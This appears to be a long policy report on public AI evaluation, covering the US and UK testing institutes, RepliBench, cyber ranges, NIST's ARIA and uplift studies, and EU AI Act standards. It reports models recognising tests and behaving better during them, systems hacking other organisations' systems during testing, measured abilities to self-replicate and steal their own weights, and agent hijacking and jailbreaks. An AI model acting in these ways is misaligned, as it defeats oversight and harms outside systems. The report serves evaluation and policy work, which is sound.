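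This can make a score badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks. If it recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tester will find misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tasks, one-fifth of the true rate. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Gasser and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran. A developer could do the same with an AI system, but a model might also learn to do it without anyone intending it.

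Official tests may be especially easy to recognise because they tend to follow a fixed public procedure. Testing products as an ordinary customer, as Whittlestone and Clark suggest, would help a little because it hides who is asking. The tasks can still look artificial, so the tester should take them from real use where possible. The tester should also compare the results with what happens after release. But according to Gasser and colleagues, NIST found in March 2026 that methods for monitoring systems after release were still at an early stage.

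A model may detect a test and behave differently during it. This is a weak argument against public funding in particular, because private testers have the same problem. It is a strong argument against certifying a language model as safe on the basis of good behavior in a test. It matters much less for simpler systems such as ship classifiers, which can't detect that they are being tested.

### The three predictions by December 2026

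Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. They gave no thresholds, and no time frame more specific than "the coming years". Governments have since adopted part of the proposal. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, 11 jurisdictions had set up an institute or similar body that tests AI models by 2026.

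The 2021 proposal predicted that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harms outsiders, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. Taylor, who founded the NIST centre, argues that the capacity to check AI is not keeping up with the technology. The hacks harmed outsiders, but they happened in tests rather than in deployed products, and they are not evidence that the companies were exploiting a lack of measurement. They support the prediction about weak government tools better than the one about companies' motives.

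The next prediction was that the information gap between companies and governments would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and hurried, imprecise lawmaking would follow. Events in June 2026 came close to this. On 2 June the US administration issued an order for voluntary federal oversight of advanced models. Ten days later it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer.

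According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Anthropic considered the flaw too narrow to justify a recall. The administration lifted the ban, a hurried executive directive rather than a law, less than three weeks after imposing it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

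The two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, so a shared measure of severity might have helped. But governments also need companies to trust their tests. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought the government's testing was inaccurate and could still lead to such drastic action.

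The third prediction was that others would fill the gap, most likely companies funding measures that suited narrow commercial interests. Companies have funded measures. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reported that Anthropic would pay for third-party evaluations. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others proposed a common framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, a measure the government had needed a few weeks earlier.

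The evidence that such measures serve narrow commercial interests is mixed. For example, FedScoop reports that the chemistry benchmark Scale AI made with CAISI is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models.

Nobody can test whether the information gap widened, because nobody measured it in 2021. Companies now publish less about how they build some models, but governments can test some models before release, which they couldn't do then. Nobody can test the claim that inaction caused these events either, because that would require a similar country that had adopted the whole proposal. Britain spends far more on its institute than the US does on CAISSI, but the British use many of the same American models, so comparing the two countries wouldn't show whether inaction was the cause.

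## Public AI institutes as makers of tests, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States each set up a public institute for testing AI in November 2023. Until then, officials had depended mostly on what companies chose to tell them. Britain launched its institute at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, where several large developers agreed that governments could help test new models before release.

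A public AI institute evaluates new models and reports the results, and it also builds new tests. The evaluations get more attention, but a report on one model loses much of its value when the developer releases the next. Others can reuse a good test on later models, at least until contamination or fast progress makes it useless.

### Software and grants from UK AISI

UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. In 2025 its funding was about £66 million a year, which is roughly consistent with an ABC News comparison between its funding and the US centre's $10 million. At the $5 million per evaluation that Krier and Wang budget, the UK institute could fund about 16 new measures a year and the US centre two, if they spent the money on nothing else.

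In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running tests, as open source. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that sets how the model receives each question and which tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. For GSM8K, the solver might add an instruction to work step by step, and the scorer would check for the number 18 in the answer about the loaves. A second laboratory that gives the model a calculator has changed the solver and may get a different score on the same questions. Such differences are visible in Inspect because the whole test is written as code.

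Inspect can also give an agent an isolated computer to work on, so that a test of hacking doesn't touch real systems. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of public benchmarks, many from outside contributors. The software makes tests easier to repeat and less expensive to run. It does little to make them valid, because running a test more consistently doesn't change what it measures.

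The institute also pays outsiders. In 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on systemic safety, or how to protect the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, followed in July 2025. A smaller call in November 2024 offered bounties for new tests of whether agents could do dangerous things on their own, which is closer to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

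### Two British measures

In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at UK AISI tried to measure how close language models were to copying themselves onto other computers and running there without permission. Nobody wants to let a model try this on the open internet, and every model of the time would probably have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test of the whole process. The team therefore split the process into four abilities: getting resources such as money and computing power, stealing the model's own files, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. They wrote 20 families of tasks, with easier and harder versions.

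Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest versions of 9. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

These percentages count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This rule is sensible for measuring a danger, since one success may be enough to cause harm, but the resulting percentage can be far higher than the model's success rate per attempt. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%.

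Scores for the parts also don't add up to a score for the whole. If copying takes four steps in a row and each has an independent 50% chance of success, all four succeed about 6% of the time. If one step is impossible, copying fails no matter how high the scores on the other steps are.

UK AISI built hacking tests that cover an attack from start to finish. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range imitates a company network that an agent has to take over in 32 steps, and the score is the number of steps completed. In March 2026 the institute reported that the average had risen from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), both with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a score is hard to interpret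 without its budget.

The best single run in that study completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole attack, so measured by expert time the run did only 43% of the work. Counting steps gives easy and hard steps equal weight, much as word error rate counts a mistake on "the" the same as a mistake on "Boston".

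A month later, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The range has no staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company. It does mean the range will soon be too easy for comparing the strongest models, and somebody will have to pay for a harder one.

### The US centre's changes of name and remit

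The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts. Under that name, the institute drafted guidance for developers on managing the risk of deliberate misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists the second draft, which was open for comments until March 2025.

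In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* describes the new mission as standards and coordination with industry rather than safety evaluation.

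The staff's work changed less than that suggests. NIST (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, listed the spread of American AI, competition with China and the security of US systems among the centre's concerns, but the centre was still testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It had also started quick evaluations of Chinese models, including whether their answers follow Communist Party talking points. The centre's autumn 2026 name, CAISSI, came from the order on "super intelligence", which NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14434.

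After changes of remit in 2025, a ministry that wants a new public measure of bias in language models can no longer count on NIST or Britain's AI Security Institute to build one. In its 2025 AI plan, the US administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. NIST still reports differences between groups in its face tests.

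The centre did build new measures of security. For its agent-hijacking work, staff built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an evolutionary search program, which tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, varies them and tries again. The score is the effort the search needs to exploit a model. NIST reports that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

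The score has the upper-bound problem in another form, because a cleverer search might break the same model with less effort.

Some of the centre's other work helps people build tests but doesn't produce any itself. Its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, covers both language models and agents. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, whose software lets evaluators run tests without developers or data owners handing over what they want to protect. In August NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment, which starts from the fact that different uses of AI need different tests. Separate programmes produced new tests with outside partners, such as Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, and the blind-testing platform that Kelley described.

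### ARIA: testing effects in use

Most of these measures test a model on a prepared task, but NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA), which began in May 2024, was meant to study what happens when ordinary people use an application. The Information Technology Laboratory at NIST runs ARIA separately from CAISI.

For the pilot, outside organisations submitted applications built on language models for one of three jobs: discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular diets, or recommending travel routes and sights. NIST chose harmless subjects because a leaked plot twist, for example, can stand in for a leaked secret without hurting anyone.

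Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, the testers sent prepared prompts to check whether the application could do its job and follow its rules. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break those rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally would. Assessors then read the conversations and marked what had gone wrong, and the people who had used the application filled in questionnaires about their experience.

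A hypothetical example shows why NIST wanted all three tests. Suppose a meal planner recommends food containing nuts to someone with a nut allergy in 1% of prepared conversations, 40% of red-team conversations and 6% of field conversations. The prepared prompts all state the allergy in the first line, but real users mention it halfway through or write "my son can't have the usual stuff", and the planner misses it. A supermarket needs the 6% figure before it offers the planner to customers, and only the field test would produce it.

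NIST combined the results into a tree of scores, which it called the Contextual Robustness Index. Assessors' marks and users' answers feed into scores for each kind of test, and those feed into a total. A reader can trace a bad total to its cause, but someone still has to choose the rules for combining the scores. The meal planner's failure rate is about 16% with equal weights and 6% with the field test alone.

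The ARIA pilot tested the procedure more than the applications, so its main product was a method rather than a ranking. That is a reasonable start for a trait with no established measure. But field tests are expensive because they need many people, and developers change their applications often, so a score for an older version may be of little use to a buyer. ARIA is therefore furthest from usable on cost, although it comes closer than the other public tests to measuring the effects that laws address.

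### Measuring uplift

NIST released a draft on uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February. Uplift is a property of a person and a model together, so a benchmark that tests only the model can't measure it. For example, a model may answer hard questions about virology and still not help a beginner in a laboratory.

The standard design for an uplift study comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or without it, give both groups the same task, and subtract one success rate from the other. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from the rest in skill or motivation. In a summer 2025 trial, 153 beginners attempted laboratory work of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. About four people with language models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with about five with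 only the internet (6.6%). These are far too few people to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Keeping the control group from using AI is also hard. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it. A study needs about 140 people per group to detect this difference by the usual standards. If a third of the control group secretly uses a chatbot at home, that group's success rate rises to 25% and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 10. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 330 people per group.

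The conditions for comparing people with and without AI keep changing. In 2022 it was easy to give a control group the internet without AI, but search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI, so those willing to take part were no longer typical. Participants also get better at using models, and by the time a six-month study is finished, developers have replaced the models it tested.

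It is even harder to settle whether beginners in a study resemble the people a government worries about. A determined group has more time and may include a trained biologist. Researchers also can't ethically give participants the real task, so they use a harmless one and have to argue that it is equally difficult.

This measure has two uses. Security officials want to know whether a model helps someone make a weapon, and the administration's AI plan also calls for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. NIST says the partnership with OpenMined covers productivity too. The same design can work for both, but the consequences of a false result differ. A company that wrongly concludes that a tool doesn't help loses some money. For weapons, missing a real effect is the worse error, so an official should look at the upper end of the margin of error and not only at the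 estimate.

### The international network

The institutes' international network formed in 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. In late 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members' first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, and covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. For a later exercise, led by Singapore, they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some kinds of harm, so an English test is poor evidence of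 how a model will behave in other languages.

A language model graded the answers and people checked its grades, but how well the two agreed also depended on the language. This can produce a false difference between countries. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, but the automatic grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English and only half in Telugu. The reported rates are then 9% and 5%, so the model looks safer in Telugu. Only someone who reads Telugu can find the error, which is a good practical reason for countries to test together.

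In 2025 the members turned to agents, with tests covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They focused on problems with the test methods rather than on comparing models. An agent may take dozens of actions to reach a result, so a grader who sees only the result may miss an earlier leak or mistake a crash for a refusal.

The network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions, according to NIST. Agreed practices are useful but weaker than a shared measure, because two institutes can follow them and still choose different prompts.

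### What the US government stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked developers to let the government review advanced models voluntarily, as much as 30 days before their trusted partners get them. It also gave three agencies the job of setting up classified benchmarking (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Treasury. CAISI, as the centre was then called, was not one of the three.

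The halt to the centre's public reports became known a week later. It was to last while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

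The concern about misuse is reasonable, because a detailed report on which attacks a model can carry out would also help an attacker choose a model. But this is a better reason to leave out details than to publish nothing, and it hardly applies to mathematics scores.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued for publishing findings in a letter to the White House on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but said that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and cited the centre's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He noted that under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

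The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the chosen agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

Blind test data have to stay secret, but a tester can publish how experts wrote the questions, how the scoring works and how large the errors are. TrojAI did roughly this. If the whole process is classified, outsiders can't check whether a score measures what officials think it does, and developers can't tell whether a bad result comes from their model or from the test.

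In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was one of the officials behind the June instruction. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the move was less of a sudden takeover than the headline suggests.

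By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, ABC News reported, and Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped. The White House had finalised the testing framework in August but not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Related documents were withheld despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them, The Information reported.

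Critics of the centre's closer ties to the White House fear interference with its findings. A law requiring the centre to publish them could guard against that. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill from June, devotes a section to the centre but offers no protection until it becomes law.

Other people already have copies of Inspect and the improved hijacking tests, and no government can withdraw them. Access to a model before its release is much harder to replace. A university can't require a developer to let it test an unreleased model, and it can't see what the centre found in the previous one.

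## European law that requires measures before they exist, 2024 to 2026

The British and American institutes mostly test models by agreement with the developers, whereas the European Union wrote several traits into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that put them on the market) to make those systems accurate and robust and to let users interpret the outputs. High-risk systems generally include software that assesses whether someone should get a loan. The Act does not specify how to measure any of the required traits.

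### What Articles 13 and 15 require

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a system must also be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 lets the provider choose the metric. If 95% of borrowers repay their loans, software that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate. A competitor might instead declare the share of future defaulters that its software identifies, and a bank could not compare the two figures.

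Article 13 requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank that uses one to assess loans. The duty is therefore owed to the bank and not to the loan applicant, who has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86. Neither article gives a way to check that an interpretation is correct, and nobody has a way to do this for large neural networks.

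The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers, who apply the word to both bad weather and deliberate attacks. Article 15 puts manipulated inputs under cybersecurity, so a hull repainted by a smuggler to fool the port's ship classifier would be a cybersecurity problem, while fog would be a robustness problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the gap between the Act's terms and machine learning research, partly to inform future benchmarks.

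The legislators knew that measures were missing. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with bodies such as measurement institutes to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". This duty is weak because it has no deadline or budget, and the Commission could probably fulfil it without paying for any tests.

### From a legal word to a number

The EU often passes product laws with general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

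1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. It did so in May 2023, before the Act was final.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes drafts.
3. Each draft goes through an enquiry, a period for public comments and a vote by national standards bodies. People in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to their national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by Europe's trade union confederation.
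4. The national bodies normally hold a final vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it then submits a satisfactory standard for reference in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

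A standard with this legal effect is called a harmonised standard. Providers don't have to follow one, but without one they must make their own case that they comply.

For the port, a standard might define an "appropriate level of robustness" as at least 75% accuracy when the classifier is tested in each of five weather conditions. Classifier B, with 80% in fog, would meet the fog requirement, and classifier A, with 55%, would be rejected. But a standard could also require only that the provider identify relevant conditions, choose suitable metrics and record the results, so two providers could follow it and set very different limits.

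Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Commission requested more than this. It wanted concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wanted a small number of requirements that apply across sectors but are clear enough to use in particular cases. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

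A comparison of two studies of medical image classifiers supports the case for standards that specify more than a metric. In one study, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier for tissue images with six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from China and tested it on American ones. Both classifiers are neural networks, and both studies compared the same metric before and after the change. A standard that named only the metric would leave out whether to test a system with attacks or with images from another country, a choice that largely determines the result.

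### What the drafts contain

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 draft on computer vision, defines about 40 metrics. One of them, intersection over union, measures how well software locates an object. It divides the overlap between the software's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box has an area of 100 and they overlap by 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43.

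A tester could calculate this score for ships in clear weather and again in fog, but the formula sets no limit on how far the score may fall. The draft's scope states that these metrics measure performance at one time under defined test conditions and don't by themselves guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. For robustness, it refers readers to another standard, Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework".

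In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), expected Part 2 to become the basic standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. The committee seems to have reorganised the series since then. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists Part 2 as the transparency standard. The German standards institute's register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still gives Part 2 its old title but describes it as covering transparency. The register now lists robustness separately as Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026. The original timetable would have required most high-risk systems to be robust from 2 August, two days earlier.

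The committee was not starting from nothing, because it had already planned to cover robustness in Part 2. But robustness is well behind other subjects:

| Subject of the standard | Stage reached | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in October 2026 | |
| Cybersecurity | Sent out for comment in May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Evaluation of computer vision | Sent out for comment in March 2026 | March 2027 |
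| Human oversight | Open for comment until 7 October 2026 | |
| Accuracy | Separate project began in August 2026 | |
| Robustness | Separate project began in August 2026 | |

The entries for accuracy and human oversight come from DIN. Catalogue records show that the computer vision draft reached enquiry about five months after the October 2025 date CEN-CENELEC had set, and that the cybersecurity draft reached enquiry more than eight months late.

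An international series on neural networks offers some help. The EU bodies have adopted its first part, which gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. A later draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, explains how to use statistical methods. Both cover only neural networks, and Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a single extra part can be specific enough for so many uses.

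AESIA published its own interim guide to fill the gap. The guide has no legal force, but it includes a worked example of a test for software that classifies reports as true or false. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each report, and checks whether the software's answers stay the same.

This is at least a defined procedure, which the Act does not provide. But random changes are poor evidence of how the software handles a liar who picks words to get a false report accepted. A random change can also remove a "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case a changed answer may be correct. The Act sets no limit on how many answers may change.

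### Missed deadlines and a later start

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver their standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft gets a positive result in its enquiry, the national bodies skip the final vote and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

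Their concern seems justified, especially for robustness. If a commenter pointed out that a draft's test uses only random damage to images, the committee could still publish the test and fix it in the next version. Meanwhile, providers could use the published test to claim that they comply.

The quality management standard came out first, in October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it can help a company keep good records of its robustness tests, but it does not specify which tests to run.

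By then the EU had postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Parliament adopted in June, attributes the delay partly to late standards and national authorities that were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

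These dates don't depend on whether the standards are finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

The computer vision draft is due to be published about a year after its enquiry starts, and the cybersecurity draft about eight months after. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to start its enquiry between December 2026 and April 2027 to be published by December 2027. The Commission would then have to review it. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity, but it would face the same shortage of accepted tests.

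The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lender's software that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone testing it against Article 15.

People also disagree about how open this work is. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Reading the standards can also cost money. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20, which is a small sum for a bank but an odd price to charge a member of the public who wants to know what a law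 means in practice.

### What European public money has bought

The Commission's clearest purchase of new tests is for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the Act's separate rules for these models, sought contractors to help assess their risks. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9.08 million in six lots. Licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender website's copy of the July notice, puts the estimate at €9.33 million.

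The contractors are to hold workshops with the AI Office, describe how a model could cause harm, and propose thresholds for when a risk becomes too high. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act*, also requires them to build new evaluation tools "private to the Commission". One winner, Technopolis Group, is to develop risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks, which come from how people and institutions use a model (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

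Keeping the tools private guards against contamination, but makers of loan software or medical scanners then can't use them. The AI Office (2026) describes its job as designing tools and evaluation methods for the whole Act, but this contract covers dangerous general-purpose models much better than the traits in Articles 13 and 15.

Since 2023 the EU and its member states have also committed more than €220 million to four networks of AI testing facilities, for factories, hospitals, farms and cities. The European Commission's call *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) offered a coordination grant to prepare facilities that would support the authorities enforcing the Act. A well-equipped laboratory makes a test easier to run, but its staff still need to know which test to run.

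*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a JRC review by Maria Eriksson and colleagues, examined about 100 studies of what goes wrong with existing benchmarks. The problems included poor validity, contamination and developers gaming the results. The review is a useful warning to anyone who wants to put a popular benchmark into a standard, but it doesn't supply a replacement.

France's national measurement laboratory, LNE, evaluates AI products for customers, and since 2021 it has certified the processes that companies use to develop AI. Like the quality management standard, this certification covers how a company works and doesn't include a robustness score for its products. In 2025 France included LNE in its new AI evaluation institute, INESIA, alongside three other public bodies.

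The EU also funds some standards work through StandICT.eu, which supports European experts who take part in that work. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* invites specialists to join the committee's working groups. Experts can write down methods they already know, but funding for a few weeks of their time won't pay for a large set of photographs of foggy harbours.

### Should the duty or the measure come first?

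The best argument for imposing the duty before a test exists is that companies have little reason to pay for a robustness test until they need one to sell their products. The release of COMPL-AI within months of the Act entering into force is some evidence for this. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow built it to connect the Act's principles to benchmarks for language models, but they drew mostly on existing benchmarks and reported that those for robustness, among others, had shortcomings.

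A vague duty can also be useful before there is an agreed number. If a provider sells a ship classifier to a port with sixty foggy days a year and has never tested it in fog, an authority can reasonably conclude that the classifier's robustness isn't "appropriate". Courts make similar judgements about whether someone took reasonable care.

If the law applied only once a measure existed, companies that disliked the law would have a reason to delay its development, and some could do so from inside the standards committees.

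American rules on car exhaust are a partly encouraging precedent. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut two kinds of emission by 90% by 1975, although they didn't yet have the technology. Regulators gave them more time, but most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Congress could set a percentage because people already knew how to measure exhaust gases, whereas the AI Act requires companies to reach a level of robustness that nobody has defined.

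The best argument for delaying a duty until it can be measured is that providers can't otherwise know whether they comply, and authorities in different countries may judge the same product differently. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty than small ones can. Tamponi and colleagues warn that overly general standards could lead to superficial compliance. A deadline can also push a committee into approving whatever metric is available, and the presumption of conformity would then give companies a reason to defend it.

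Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief in one of the affected industries. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time. She is right about the postponement where measurement is concerned, because postponing a deadline does not fund the development of a test.

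The delays are good evidence that a legal duty isn't enough to produce a measure. More than three years after the Commission's request, the committee has published a standard on management but has only just given robustness its own project. One reason is probably that the Commission asked for standards that reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. A committee can do that for accuracy, which already had dozens of metrics, but for robustness somebody has to do the research first. Slow consensus and late national authorities also caused some of the delay.

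These projects are weaker evidence for waiting. Nobody knows whether they would exist without the Act, and robustness had no accepted measure in the decades before it. It would be better to keep the fixed dates and enforce what authorities can already check, such as whether a provider tested its system in foreseeable conditions and reported the results honestly. Numerical limits could follow once there are tests to support them.

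Someone would still have to build those tests. Tamponi and colleagues propose a public repository, maintained by the standards bodies, that would link test methods to particular uses and risks. Providers could suggest new methods and report how well existing ones worked, so the repository could change faster than a standard. Because providers may suggest tests that favour their own products, someone independent would need to try the tests first. A measurement laboratory such as LNE is better equipped to do that than a standards committee.

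## How public bodies commission a missing measure: the programmes of 2026

A standards committee that finds no accepted test for robustness can't order one, because it has no research budget. Ministries and research agencies can fund the work or assign staff to it, and four programmes running in 2026 did this in different ways. Britain signed a contract with its national measurement laboratory. DARPA invited American universities to compete for research awards in a programme called AI Forge. NIST asked owners of unpublished data to contribute it to a testing platform called AITE, and its AI centre, CAISI, worked with Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem.

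The form of the commission largely settles who controls the measure:

| Programme | Who defines the trait | Who builds the test | Who holds the test data | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for AI Measurement (UK) | The laboratory, after a public consultation | The laboratory and companies it supports | Not fixed in the contract notice | Not fixed in the contract notice |
| AI Forge (US) | Government agencies and large AI companies | University teams | The teams, which are expected to share their work | The programme's council, then the public |
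| AITE (US) | The owner of the data | The owner, with NIST | NIST | The public |
| DualChem (US) | Scale AI, with advice from government experts | Scale AI | Scale AI | The public |

### A contract with a measurement laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900, is Britain's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. According to NPL, each country has only one such institute, which maintains the national measurement standards. An inspector can check a shop's scale against weights that a laboratory has compared with more accurate weights, and so on up to the national standard. Each comparison in this chain has a known uncertainty, but there is no such chain for checking an AI system's robustness score.

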